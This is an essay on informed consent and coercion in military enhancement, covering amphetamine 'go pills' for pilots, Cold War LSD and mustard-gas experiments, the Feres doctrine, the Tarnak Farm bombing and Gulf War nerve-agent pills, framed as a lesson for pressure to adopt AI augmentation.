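# Consent under command: what military enhancement suggests about pressure to adopt AI augmentation

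## Consent, coercion and the duty to obey

Military enhancement is the use of drugs, devices or other interventions to raise the performance of healthy service members. Pfaff (2020) recounts in *Soldier Enhancement Ethics and the Lessons of World War I* that European armies experimented with coca as early as the 1820s and used cocaine on a mass scale in the First World War. Later forces used amphetamines, and laboratories are now developing devices that record or stimulate brain activity. Armed forces also give healthy troops vaccines and pills to protect them against disease or enemy weapons. In all these cases, the right that medicine gives a competent adult to refuse an intervention conflicts with a service member's duty under military law to carry out a lawful order.

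A related problem arises when a commander or employer expects someone to use AI augmentation, which is artificial intelligence used to extend a person's own thinking, memory or judgement. The military cases are older, and courts, legislatures and doctors have argued over them for decades. Understanding those arguments requires a little philosophy of consent and some law, mostly American.

### What valid consent requires

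*Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the term as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Suppose a commander recommends that a private take a pill to stay awake through a night operation.

Soldiers rarely lack the competence to consent. A private is a healthy adult, and Amoroso and Wenger insist in *The Human Volunteer in Military Biomedical Research*, a chapter of a US Army textbook, that enlisting does not take away anyone's ability to make sound decisions. But two days without sleep might, and that is when someone is likely to offer a soldier a stimulant.

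The information requirement is harder to meet. Someone has to tell the private what the pill does, what its risks are and what the alternatives are, such as a relief crew. How much detail is enough depends on whether the legal standard is what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would. A private who hopes to become a pilot may care about a side effect that doesn't matter to anyone else. Concealing known side effects invalidates consent, but failing to mention ones that science has not yet discovered does not.

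People do not always understand what they are told. Research volunteers tend to overestimate a trial's benefits and underestimate its risks, even after an explanation in plain language. Similarly, a private who sits through a briefing and signs at the end may not have understood it. Some philosophers think the private is owed only a fair opportunity to understand, while others require actual understanding.

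Most of the difficulty in the military concerns freedom to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who asks a patient to join the doctor's own study. The patient fears that saying no will mean worse care, although the doctor has not said so. If the fear is well founded, the usual norm treats the consent as invalid. Even when the doctor did nothing to cause the fear, many people doubt that the consent is valid, because the gap in power makes the fear reasonable. A commander has much more power than a doctor, including power over duties, leave and promotion. Recruits learn from the start to follow people of higher rank, and Amoroso and Wenger warn that rank can intimidate a volunteer without anyone intending it.

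Consent has to be more robust when the intervention is riskier, more controversial or more intimate, and when the person proposing it has a greater conflict of interest. A commander who needs the operation to succeed has an obvious conflict, which matters much more when the proposal is an amphetamine than when it is a cup of coffee.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

Modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q into not doing A if two conditions hold. First, P, aiming to stop Q from doing A, credibly tells Q that P will attach a consequence to A that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it. Second, Q holds back partly to avoid that consequence. In the private's case, A is refusing the pill.

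Ordinary offers, like threats, can attach an unwelcome consequence to a choice, as when a travel agent says "no payment, no holiday". The difference depends on a baseline, the situation the person would be in without the proposal. If the outcome the person likes less is worse than that baseline, the proposal is a threat; otherwise it is an offer. The robber makes a threat because people who keep their wallets do not normally get hurt, while the travel agent makes an offer because people who pay nothing do not normally get a holiday.

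"Normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, as an example from Nozick shows. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is still the usual starting point, used a moral baseline and a two-part test. On his account, a proposal is coercive if both conditions hold: refusing would leave the person worse off than they ought to be, often because the threatened outcome would violate a right, and the person has no reasonable choice but to give in.

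A commander who says of a stimulant, "take it or be grounded", is threatening the pilot by the statistical baseline, because pilots usually fly. By the moral baseline, it depends on whether the pilot is entitled to fly. If a commander may give or withdraw flying assignments, grounding takes away nothing the pilot had a claim to. Kiener gives a civilian parallel in *Coercion*. On moralised views, an employer who says "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" does not coerce, but one who threatens to fire an employee for refusing sex does.

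That does not fully answer the pilot's complaint. Keeping an exhausted pilot out of one ten-hour mission is a safety measure that would make sense even if the pill did not exist, but that justification does not cover ending a pilot's career for refusing the pill. Some philosophers hold that even a legitimate act becomes coercive when someone improperly ties it to a demand, as in blackmail, and a punitive grounding could be coercive in this way. Wertheimer's second condition also matters, because missing one flight is easier to bear than losing a profession. So the phrase alone does not settle whether the pilot is coerced. We also need to know why the commander would ground the pilot, and for how long.

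Other philosophers reject moral baselines, pointing out that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces someone legitimately. Scott Anderson defines coercion as the use of a large difference in power to constrain what another person can do. By that definition much of military life would be coercive, and perhaps it is. But as Kiener notes, defenders of such views often admit that they cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates consent, which is what we need to know about a soldier's signature.

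Pfaff argues that offering a performance-enhancing drug to soldiers who will go into combat either way is a form of coercion, because they must choose between side effects and a greater chance of death. That choice alone doesn't make the offer coercive. A civilian with a fatal disease faces the same choice about a drug with harsh side effects, and nobody thinks the doctor who offers it coerces the patient. But the army, unlike the doctor, also decides who faces the danger. That difference supports Pfaff's remedy, which is that soldiers who decline the drug should not have to run the same risks as those who take it.

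### Orders, penalties and free offers

A commander can put the pill to the private in four ways, and they differ in what refusal costs.

A direct order to take the pill applies whether or not the private consents. Broadly, an order is lawful if it comes from someone with authority to give it, serves a military purpose and does not conflict with the Constitution or a statute. US military courts presume that orders are lawful, so a soldier who refuses one takes the risk that a court will uphold it. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, wilful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer can bring a dishonourable discharge and up to five years' confinement, and in time of war the maximum penalty is death. Commanders also have milder options, such as taking away rank or pay without a trial.

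Sources disagree about whether such an order can cover any drug at all. A 2008 commentary in *Nature* stated that the law requires US soldiers to take medication for the sake of their performance if ordered to. Annas and Annas (2009), in *Enhancing the Fighting Force*, reply that this considerably overstates the law, and the US Air Force had pilots sign a form describing their stimulant as voluntary.

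A "voluntary" offer with a penalty attached is harder to recognise. During the Vietnam War, the Army kept a platoon of test volunteers at its laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts. Amoroso and Wenger report that the volunteers signed consent forms but also learned that anyone who refused two studies in a row would be sent to Vietnam. A place at Natick was an attractive offer to recruits who already expected to go to Vietnam, but once they lived there, the prospect of removal for refusing worked as a threat. Fifteen volunteers attended a reunion in 1997, many with fond memories. None could recall anyone refusing a study or anyone being sent to Vietnam. This kind of pressure is hard to find in the records afterwards because a penalty may never need to be carried out if everyone believes in it.

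Soldiers can face implicit coercion even when nobody has announced a penalty for refusing. If the sergeant and the rest of the squad take the pill, a private can guess what they will think of anyone who falls asleep. This is not coercion in Wertheimer's sense, because nobody has made a threat, but it can still undermine consent, as the example of the doctor's anxious patient illustrates.

When an offer is free, a private can refuse it without penalty and knows this. The Army has at times tried to make such offers. A 1955 recruitment briefing stressed that volunteers had the privilege of withdrawing at any time without criticism. Even so, a letter read to candidates at Natick from 1959 promised excellent housing, plenty of free time and very little kitchen duty. These rewards are not threats, but they show how much of a soldier's daily comfort is controlled by the institution making the request.

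### Treatment, protection, enhancement and research

The same pill can fall under different consent rules depending on its purpose. If a soldier has a sleep disorder, the pill is treatment, and under ordinary medical ethics the patient can refuse it. If the soldier is healthy and the pill is meant to keep them working longer at night, it is enhancement. A pill or vaccine that guards healthy troops against a threat is a protective measure. If the Army wants to learn how the pill affects soldiers in general, it is conducting research.

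Pfaff distinguishes enhancements from other equipment by what they do to the body. An exoskeleton that a soldier steps into is a machine like a tank, but one that needs a chip in the brain is an enhancement. By that standard, AI software on a laptop is not an enhancement, however much it changes the user's work. Pfaff also thinks protective measures are easier to justify imposing without consent. If a protective drug poses a similar risk to everyone, and so does the enemy weapon, giving the drug benefits some people and leaves nobody worse off relative to the others. This reasoning depends on knowing the drug's side effects, and little may be known about those of a new drug.

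Research has the strictest rules. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles by a US national commission, defines research as activity that tests a hypothesis and adds to generalisable knowledge, and calls for ethical review of any activity that includes an element of it. The usual justification is that a researcher aims at knowledge, while a doctor treating a patient aims at that patient's good. Under US federal regulations, researchers must tell volunteers that they can refuse or withdraw without penalty or loss of benefits to which they are otherwise entitled. This makes the pilot's case much easier, because grounding a pilot as punishment for declining to join a study would break the rule whether or not there is a right to fly.

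Whether soldiers are asked for consent can therefore depend on whether an activity is labelled an experiment or training, and the institution that wants the pill taken usually chooses the label. On 1 November 1951, in an exercise called Desert Rock I, the Army stationed more than 600 soldiers seven miles from an atomic explosion. The exercise was designed like an experiment, though a poor one, with a control group back at base. Soldiers filled in questionnaires before and after, and investigators monitored blood pressure and heart rate in the group that watched the blast. Amoroso and Wenger explain that the commander regarded the exercise as training and so did not obtain the soldiers' consent.

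Regulators approve drugs for particular uses. When an army wants to use a drug for a new purpose, the drug becomes investigational, meaning not approved for that purpose, even if doctors have prescribed it for decades against another illness.

### The Nuremberg Code, mustard gas and LSD

From 1925, the US Army required volunteers for experimental research. In 1943 the Navy used consent forms when it tested an influenza vaccine on prisoners at San Quentin. In the same decade it exposed almost 2,000 of its own personnel to mustard gas without adequately telling them what the experiments involved. Many developed lasting lung and eye damage. The studies were secret and the participation records did not survive, so former subjects struggled to get compensation until Congress approved it in 1991.

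In 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried German doctors for experiments on prisoners and set out ten principles for judging such experiments, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." In February 1953 the US Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, adopted the Code for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. His memorandum was top secret until 1975. An Air Force general who had supervised flights through radioactive clouds, and flown some of them, told investigators in 1995 that he had never heard of it.

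Meanwhile the Army was studying LSD, both as a weapon that might disable troops and as an aid to interrogation. Some subjects were volunteers, and others apparently did not know they were in an experiment. James Stanley, a master sergeant at Fort Knox, volunteered in February 1958 for what looked like a test of protective clothing against chemical weapons. Researchers secretly gave him LSD four times that month. In a 1959 study, Army intelligence reasoned that national security might permit "a more tolerant interpretation of moral-ethical values" and that proper security could keep the drug's use hidden.

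The Army had rules on consent before the scandals broke. The Army Surgeon General issued an unclassified memorandum based on the Code in 1954, and a full Army regulation on research volunteers followed in 1962. The public learned of the LSD tests only in the mid-1970s, which brought outside scrutiny. A Senate report of 1976 condemned the neglect of informed consent, and in the same decade, with the Tuskegee syphilis study also fresh in mind, the government put in place most of its present protections for research subjects. Review boards now examine a study before it begins, so consent no longer depends on whether an officer knows the rules.

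### Feres and Stanley

Stanley learned about the LSD in December 1975, when the Army wrote to ask for help with a study of the drug's long-term effects on "volunteers". By then Stanley had left the Army and was divorced. In a later lawsuit, Stanley blamed the drug for hallucinations, memory loss and violent episodes at home.

Civilians injured by a federal employee's negligence can generally sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court read an exception into the Act for service members whose injuries arise from activity "incident to service". Lower courts held that the exception covered Stanley, who then tried to sue the responsible officials personally for violating the Constitution. The Court ruled five to four that he could not. In *United States et al. v. Stanley*, Scalia (1987) assumed for the sake of argument that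 some of the officials were not Stanley's superiors and that Stanley had not been acting under their orders when he was given the LSD, but still held that the suit was barred. The majority reasoned that deciding case by case whether a suit would harm discipline would itself force officers to explain their commands in court, so it preferred a clear line and used the "incident to service" test from *Feres*. Scalia acknowledged that where to draw the line was "essentially a policy judgment".

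Suits to stop an unlawful practice remain possible, but as Brennan pointed out in his dissent, an order to stop comes too late for people already injured. It helps even less against a secret experiment, because people don't ask a court to halt something they don't know is happening.

The *Feres* doctrine has few defenders but remains in force. In November 2025 the Court declined to hear the case of Cameron Beck, an Air Force sergeant who was riding his motorcycle home for lunch when a government driver, distracted by a phone, turned in front of him and killed him. Sotomayor (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, called *Feres* "a difficult decision to justify" but left it to Congress to fix. Thomas, who has long wanted to overrule *Feres*, dissented from the decision not to hear the case. *Policymaking from the bench has harmed servicemembers for more than 75 years* (Scacchi and Levine, 2026),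 written for a legal advocacy group in August 2026, still described the bar as in force. Injured service members can claim disability benefits. Under a defence law for the 2020 fiscal year, they can also seek payment for certain cases of military medical malpractice, but they must do so through an administrative claim instead of a suit under the 1946 Act.

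## Stimulants for pilots and soldiers

American service members can rarely sue over an injury, so the safeguards that apply before they take a drug are especially important. Stimulants are a useful case because armed forces have issued them for more than eighty years, and because the US military eventually put in writing what doctors should tell a pilot about the drug and what might happen to a pilot who refused it.

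Most of this history concerns amphetamines. American doctors began prescribing amphetamine in 1937. It increases the release of chemicals that stimulate the nervous system, and a small dose makes a tired person alert again for several hours. US pilots mostly know it as dextroamphetamine, sold as Dexedrine. Methamphetamine is a closely related drug.

### Pervitin, Benzedrine and Vietnam

In the Second World War the German army issued methamphetamine, under the brand name Pervitin, to keep troops awake on long missions. Tank crews took so much of it that it became known as "tank chocolate". The Royal Air Force gave its aircrews Benzedrine, an amphetamine tablet, for flights on which sleep threatened their performance. Goodley (2020), in *Pharmacological performance enhancement and the military*, adds that the British Army issued amphetamines partly because they lifted soldiers' mood and made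 them fight harder. A soldier who accepts a tablet to stay awake has not obviously consented to one that makes danger easier to face.

Sources disagree about whether US troops used the drugs during the war. Cornum, Caldwell and Cornum (1997), in *Stimulant Use in Extended Flight Operations*, write that US troops reportedly had no access to them. Goodley, who could draw on later histories, lists US troops among the users.

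Goodley cites a 1971 US government report which found that the armed forces in Vietnam had received 225 million stimulant tablets between 1966 and 1969, most of them Dexedrine. Cornum and colleagues found almost no written records of how aircrews used them, so they interviewed pilots. Lance McElhiney, who flew helicopter gunships, remembered stimulants being available "like candy", with essentially no control over how much anyone took or how often. Paco Geisler, who flew fighters, remembered feeling nervous and "wired". Under those conditions, a doctor could probably have told a pilot little about the risks, which depend heavily on the dose.

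Civilian doctors had meanwhile found that patients who took amphetamine to lose weight needed ever larger doses for the same effect, and that prolonged heavy use could cause insomnia, paranoia and psychosis. By the 1960s and 1970s many people were taking it for pleasure, and strict legal controls followed. Another worry, specific to the military, was that commanders would use drugs to get superhuman effort out of people instead of letting them rest. Cornum and colleagues, who favour giving pilots stimulants, call this "command abuse" and concede that it was evidently a problem in the Second World War and possibly in Vietnam.

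### Go pills in the 1991 Gulf War

The US Air Force first approved amphetamines in 1960, when Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, allowed limited use. Tactical Air Command, which flew the fighters, followed in 1962. A fighter pilot flying alone cannot hand over the controls or walk around, and an ocean crossing or a long patrol is dull enough to put a tired person to sleep. Pilots came to call the 5-milligram Dexedrine tablet a "go pill" and the sedative that helped them sleep afterwards a "no-go pill".

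On 19 January 1991, *23 TFW Battle Staff Directive #4* (Sawyer, 1996), a brief order made public five years after the war, limited the pilots of one fighter wing to two go tablets at a time. It stated that the effect lasted about four hours, that pilots could take the tablets at their own discretion, and that the tablets were no substitute for proper rest. It did not mention side effects, although pilots already had some experience of them because Tactical Air Command tested all its aircrews on the ground with both the stimulant and a sedative.

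*The use of amphetamines in U.S. Air Force tactical operations* (1995) reports that in May 1991 the command sent an anonymous survey to every tactical squadron that had fought. GulfLINK's *Use of Stimulant/Sedative Medications*, a page from the Pentagon's archive of Gulf War documents, gives the results for the 464 fighter pilots who replied, about 43% of those asked. On the long flights out to the Gulf, 65% had taken go pills, and 57% took them at least once during the war. Of those who used them during the war, 17% did so routinely, 58% occasionally and 25% only once, so about one in ten respondents was a routine user.

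Sixty-one percent of users called the pills essential to their missions. The Air Force reported no adverse side effects, but listed one suspected case of nausea, two of jitteriness and one of spatial disorientation, in which a pilot flying without outside visual cues loses track of the aircraft's position. Many of the pilots were tired: 38% had worked days of more than fourteen hours, and 23% had rested for less than six hours between duties.

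Use ranged from 3% to 96% across units and was highest where pilots flew long patrols, which suggests that pilots took the pills because of the work and not because of a general expectation that they would. But a pilot who declines in a squadron where 96% accept will stand out, and the published results contain no figures on whether pilots felt free to refuse. More than half of those surveyed did not reply.

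The Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center's *Performance Maintenance During Continuous Flight Operations* (2000), a guide for Navy flight surgeons, describes an F-15 squadron whose commander made every pilot carry Dexedrine on every flight but let them decide whether to take it. That is close to the most a commander can require while still leaving the choice to the pilot. According to the guide, the squadron had 35 pilots, the fewest of any F-15 squadron in the war, and flew the most hours. The commander discouraged pilots who didn't need the drug from using it, and never took any in the war zone.

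This commander also said that the availability of the pills had not led anyone to increase the squadron's workload. Several members insisted that the squadron could not have kept up its flying without the pills. Both claims may be true, but together they suggest that the pills made up for a shortage of pilots. The commander thought that 1.25 pilots per aircraft was about right in peacetime but too few for combat. Valid consent includes knowing the alternatives, and the obvious alternative to a pill was to have a second pilot take the next flight, which no individual pilot could choose.

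### The consent form

Soon after the war, the Air Force chief of staff, General Merrill McPeak, banned the pills. Cornum and colleagues date the order to March 1991, while press reports give 1992. McPeak told ABC News' *U.S. Combat Pilots on Speed* that anyone who needed a pill to face something tough was "in the wrong business". Cornum and colleagues argued that the ban exposed aircrews to the real risk of fatigue to remove a theoretical one. They also suggested that the military might keep its use of stimulants classified to avoid trouble with the press. That secrecy would have made it harder for pilots to find independent information about the drugs.

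Bonné, reporting for MSNBC in January 2003, dates the return of the stimulant programme to 1996, when pilots were flying long night missions over the Balkans. The Navy approved its own version in 2000, and its guide for flight surgeons describes the procedure.

A pilot first tried the drug in a voluntary test on the ground, on a day with no flying. The flight surgeon, a doctor who looks after aircrews, asked about high blood pressure, irregular heartbeat and any history of drug or alcohol abuse. The pilot took one tablet and later another, noted how long each took to work, and scored effects such as irritability and visual disturbance from 0 to 3. The last question was whether the drug would have compromised flying safety at any point.

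The pilot then signed a second form to use the drug on missions. A commanding officer had to authorise it, and could do so only in combat or in exceptional circumstances. The flight surgeon issued enough tablets for one or two flights and collected any left over when the period of continuous flying ended. The Air Force was stricter about leftovers. Bonné reports that its flight surgeons collected them after each flight and accounted for every pill.

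In the second form, which is a page long, the pilot acknowledges that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved Dexedrine for managing fatigue, and that the decision to take it "is mine alone". The form lists side effects, including insomnia, nervousness, palpitations, euphoria and depression, and the risk of addiction from prolonged use at higher doses. The pilot then confirms that use is voluntary and that they cannot be punished for refusing. But if the pilot declines when the drug "appears indicated", the commander may have to decide, on the flight surgeon's advice, "whether or not I should be considered unfit to fly a given mission".

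The disclosure in the form is better than anything pilots seem to have had in Vietnam, but it omits two points that matter a good deal to someone flying a fighter. Elsewhere in the guide, the Navy lists "channelized attention", a narrowing of focus, among the drug's effects, and admits that nobody knows how the drug affects a pilot's tolerance of the strong forces in a tight turn. The form also gives the drug's purpose as controlling "chronic fatigue". In the guide, that term means a medical or psychological problem, and the fatigue of healthy people who fly too much is called operational fatigue, so a pilot who took the form literally would think the tablet was a treatment.

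For the purposes of consent, giving pilots stimulants is an enhancement, although the Navy preferred to call it "performance maintenance" on the grounds that the drug only restores what fatigue has taken away. A healthy pilot is more alert with the drug than without it, and the remedy for ordinary tiredness is sleep.

Ediger, in *Ethical Considerations in Use of Medications by Military Aircrew*, lists three safeguards for voluntary consent: protection for people who refuse, effective education, and oversight by the community or some other fairly neutral body. For the first two, the Navy's procedure provides a written promise not to punish refusal and a briefing from a doctor. It is much weaker on oversight, because the commander who needs the mission flown authorises the drug, and the doctor who supervises its use belongs to the same organisation.

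### Is "unfit to fly" a threat?

Whether the clause is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, which here is what would happen to the same tired pilot if the pill did not exist.

Suppose the pilot is so exhausted that any careful commander would keep them on the ground. Then refusing the pill costs nothing that fatigue had not already cost, and the pill is an offer, a way of flying after all. Now suppose that the mission is one commanders used to give to pilots who had taken nothing. The pilot would have flown, and loses the mission only by refusing, so compared with what usually happens the clause is a threat. This second case is realistic. Air Force pilots flew without the pills while the ban was in force, and Charles Sipe, a retired Navy captain, told Bonné that patrols of ten to twelve hours were standard in the Cold War and that nobody ever suggested taking anything. (Sipe flew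 a large patrol aircraft, where conditions are easier than in a fighter.)

If the baseline is what the pilot is entitled to, the clause looks less objectionable. Read strictly, it is a safety rule that covers one mission at a time, requires a safety reason and medical advice, and rules out punishment. It would become something worse if a commander used it against a rested pilot, or used it repeatedly in a campaign where every mission was long, because a pilot whom the commander judges unfit for every mission is grounded.

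In practice the pressure probably comes before the flight. A pilot decides whether to swallow the tablet hours after takeoff, when no commander can intervene, so the clause mostly affects whether the pilot agrees to take the pills along. *Program keeps pilots awake, alert* (Elliott, 2003), an Air Force news article, quotes Colonel Tom Hyde as saying that pilots did not have to carry them, although it was advisable. But a newspaper story reposted by rave.ca lists agreement to carry them among the many criteria that a commander and flight surgeon might use in approving a pilot for a mission, and Bonné found that some commanders insisted on it. Carrying a pill is a small burden compared with swallowing one, but it leaves the pilot with a drug within reach at four in the morning that a superior has endorsed.

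Ediger, a military doctor, thought that pressure to prescribe came more often from pilots than from commanders. Pilots identify strongly with their work, tend to neglect their long-term health, and may see the drug as a way to stay in the mission. The Navy guide advises that a flight surgeon can help an exhausted aviator "save face" by ordering them not to fly, which spares them from admitting to a superior that they are too tired. If admitting tiredness is embarrassing, then losing a mission for refusing a pill will be too, even if the form is worded politely. Goodley points out that when only some members of a unit take a drug, they may carry extra risk and work for the rest, which gives them a reason to resent those who refuse.

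### The Tarnak Farm bombing

On the night of 17 April 2002, Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach of the Illinois Air National Guard were about to return to base in Kuwait after a ten-hour patrol over Afghanistan. Schmidt saw gunfire near Kandahar and believed their two F-16s were under fire. The gunfire came from Canadian soldiers training at a site called Tarnak Farms. Annas and Annas recount that Schmidt asked for clearance to attack and about 35 seconds later dropped a 500-pound bomb. Soon afterwards, a controller refused the request and warned of friendly forces in the area. Four Canadians died and eight were wounded.

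The Air Force had given the pilots go pills for the mission. Both faced charges including involuntary manslaughter, and up to 64 years in prison, according to ABC News. At a January 2003 hearing on whether they should face a court-martial, Umbach's lawyer argued that the pills might have impaired their judgement (Lawrence Journal-World, *Pilots used pep pills before friendly fire bombing*). The defence also disputed that the pilots had taken them voluntarily. *US pilots in friendly fire case 'were given amphetamines'* (Buncombe, 2003) reported the lawyers' claim that the Air Force routinely forced the pilots to take the drug.

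Annas and Annas write that both pilots had signed the consent form. They cite the Navy guide for the form's text, though their quotation differs slightly from the Navy's wording. By signing, the pilots affirmed that use was voluntary, but their lawyers said it was not. The signatures are weak evidence, since a pilot under pressure would have signed too. The lawyers' statement is also weak evidence, because their clients were facing prison.

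The Air Force replied that fatigue was the greater danger. Elliott's article, dated the day the hearing opened, reported that fatigue had contributed to 391 Air Force aircraft accidents between 1991 and 2002, and that a person who has been awake for 24 hours reacts like someone with a blood alcohol level of 0.10, then above the legal driving limit in most states. Air Force officials also said that amphetamines had never caused an accident. But Cornum and colleagues had admitted six years earlier that, without suitable reports, nobody could determine how the drug affected safety. The accident figures make a good case against sending exhausted people to fly, but they don't show that a pilot on Dexedrine is as safe as a rested one.

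A US military investigation estimated that Schmidt was "likely performing at 91 per cent cognitive effectiveness", according to The Globe and Mail's *U.S. Pilots 'Guinea Pigs,' Lawyer Says*, and the doctors who prescribed the pills believed that both men had tolerated them well. The investigation also criticised the Air Force's use of amphetamines. There were other explanations for the mistake. The pilots said that nobody had told them about the Canadian exercise and that they had heard warnings of Taliban ambushes around Kandahar. Five other F-16 pilots testified that Schmidt had followed reasonable procedure.

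In June 2003 the general in charge decided against a court-martial. The U.S. Air Force's *AF won't court-martial F-16 pilots* announced that Umbach would receive a reprimand for failures of leadership and could expect support if he asked to retire. Schmidt faced disciplinary proceedings without a trial, accused of, among other things, failing to make sure the target was not friendly and failing to stand by as an airborne controller had directed. In July 2004 he received a reprimand for having "rashly decided" that the target was an enemy position, and lost the right to fly Air Force aircraft. His appeal failed the next month.

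Annas and Annas suspect the Air Force had a motive to blame the pilots, since a finding against the pills would have embarrassed it in front of Canada and the medical profession, but they acknowledge they have no proof. Without a trial, no court-martial had to decide whether the pills had affected Schmidt's judgement or whether either pilot could really have refused them.

### Trials with tired aviators

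Controlled experiments are a better guide to what the drugs do. Cornum and colleagues describe work in which helicopter pilots who had gone a night without sleep flew a simulator between 1 a.m. and 5 p.m. Each pilot did this twice, once on a placebo and once on dextroamphetamine. On the placebo, their control of the aircraft got steadily worse, especially between 3 and 10 a.m., to a point that would have threatened safety, and it recovered only slightly in the afternoon. On a low dose of dextroamphetamine, they flew as well as when rested all day.

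Caldwell, who co-wrote the article, had led these experiments, so its argument for lifting the ban rested partly on Caldwell's own results. Still, comparing each pilot with themselves is a sound design, and the effect was large. The experiment supports the Air Force's claim that the drug keeps a tired pilot flying accurately. It is less informative about Tarnak Farm, because holding a course in a simulator does not test whether a pilot who thinks someone is shooting will wait for an answer.

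Attention has since shifted to modafinil, a stimulant that reached the US market in 1998 as a treatment for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* reports a recent trial in which eleven military student pilots stayed awake for 24 hours twice, once with two 200-milligram doses of modafinil and once with a placebo, in random order. At 2 and 4 a.m., the drug made them less sleepy and improved their performance on a standard test of vigilance.

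The trial also compared how much the drug helped each student. Some gained more than others, and these differences were very consistent (0.90 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement). The trial had only eleven students, but if the finding holds up, it is a good argument for testing each pilot on the ground first. It also makes the wording of the Navy's consent form harder to defend. Dexedrine may "appear indicated" for a mission but do little for the particular pilot who declines it, and if the effects of stimulants vary between people in this way, refusing can be a reasonable medical judgement.

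*Fatigue in Aviation*, a research review, evaluates modafinil favourably for sleep-deprived pilots and lists headache as the most common side effect. Most of the studies it covers kept people awake for more than 40 hours, far longer than most missions last, and the drug may have limited benefit for people who have slept normally.

### Pilots who went without

Military life does not always make a recommended drug compulsory in practice, since many pilots decline. During the Gulf War, 43% of the Air Force pilots who answered the survey took no go pills in combat. David Caskey, an F-15 pilot who used them routinely on long crossings, told Cornum and colleagues that some pilots refused because they didn't need them. He mentioned no penalty for refusing, but recalled that an entire flight bound for Germany once had to divert to England because some of its pilots could not stay awake.

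The Air Force seldom issued the pills in Europe. Officials there told Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, that they had received about a dozen requests to distribute them in a year when pilots flew thousands of missions. Captain Marc Garceau took two on a 13-hour flight to Florida in 2002 and compared the effect to a can or two of Coke. Many other pilots in his squadron decided not to take any.

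The Navy used them even less. *Navy: No to "Go Pills"*, a short item on Military.com, reports that its pilots took the pills only three times in the first two years after approval, relying on coffee and cola instead. It overstates the contrast with the Air Force by treating that service's survey figures of 58% and 17% as shares of all pilots, when they are shares of those who took the pills. The contrast is still real, but it is better evidence about commanders than about individual freedom, because Navy pilots needed a commanding officer's authorisation to take the drug, and few people have to refuse a drug that commanders rarely ask for.

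The F-15 squadron from the Gulf War shows individual choice more clearly, since every pilot had the drug in the cockpit. The Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center reports that some pilots saw no personal benefit in it but still wanted it available for the others. Their commander took none in the war zone, so a pilot who brought the tablets back unused would have been following the commander's example.

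These cases suggest that the pressure on a pilot depends on the commander, the length of the mission and the number of spare pilots. The pressure is weakest when someone else can fly or the flight is short enough to manage on coffee. Pilots need the consent form least in those situations, but that is also where it protects them best.

### Dextroamphetamine and modafinil today

The Air Force now approves two stimulants, dextroamphetamine and modafinil, and three sleeping pills. Jedick, a doctor who writes for the website Go Flight Medicine, says the approval covers only certain aircrew in particular operational situations. Pilots' use of modafinil against fatigue is off-label, meaning that the regulator approved the drug for something else. Half of a dose is still in the body 12 to 15 hours later, so a pilot who takes it to get through the night may still feel it when it is time to sleep.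 Federal aviation rules bar civilian pilots in the United States from using amphetamines, and Bonné reports that they may take nothing stronger than caffeine to stay awake.

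## Nerve-agent pills and botulinum vaccine in the 1991 Gulf War

During the 1991 Gulf War, American fighter pilots could refuse Dexedrine, but commanders ordered hundreds of thousands of troops to take pyridostigmine bromide, a pill meant to help them survive nerve gas. About 8,000 troops also received a vaccine against botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. Both protective products were investigational for these uses, so US law normally required informed consent. The Pentagon persuaded the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a civilian regulator, to waive that requirement on the understanding that troops would at least learn what they were taking, but most apparently did not.

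### What the pill does

A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing a chemical called acetylcholine, which the enzyme acetylcholinesterase then breaks down. Nerve agents such as sarin, soman and VX disable the enzyme, so acetylcholine builds up and overstimulates muscles and organs, which can be fatal.

Pyridostigmine binds to the same enzyme, but only temporarily. Nerve agent cannot bind to the enzyme molecules that the drug already occupies, and those molecules start working again as the drug wears off. The pill does not protect anyone by itself, so an exposed soldier must still inject the antidotes atropine, which blocks the effects of the excess acetylcholine, and 2-PAM, which removes the nerve agent from the enzyme.

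The pill is mainly useful against soman, whose bond with the enzyme becomes permanent within minutes, too soon for 2-PAM to break it. Sarin's bond takes hours to become permanent, so the antidotes have time to work without the pill. The pill might even do harm against sarin. *Is Military Research Hazardous to Veterans' Health?* (1994), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, cites experiments in which pyridostigmine made the antidotes less effective in rodents exposed to sarin or VX. Military scientists concluded that troops should take the drug only when the threat was soman. Iraq had sarin, and the staff saw no reason for the Pentagon to have thought soman was the more likely weapon.

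Even against soman, the treatment may have been too weak. The combination protected monkeys when they also received 0.4 milligrams of atropine per kilogram of body weight, or about 27 milligrams for a 150-pound soldier, but the kits issued to troops held 6 milligrams. The Pentagon later told the committee that it had set the dose for safety, not effectiveness, because atropine itself blurs vision and speeds up the heart. Medics could have given more atropine to soldiers who reached them in time.

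### Why both products were investigational

The FDA had approved pyridostigmine in 1955 for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, but had never approved it for protecting healthy people from nerve agents. Researchers could not ethically expose volunteers to lethal doses of nerve agent to test the pill, so the evidence that it worked came from animals.

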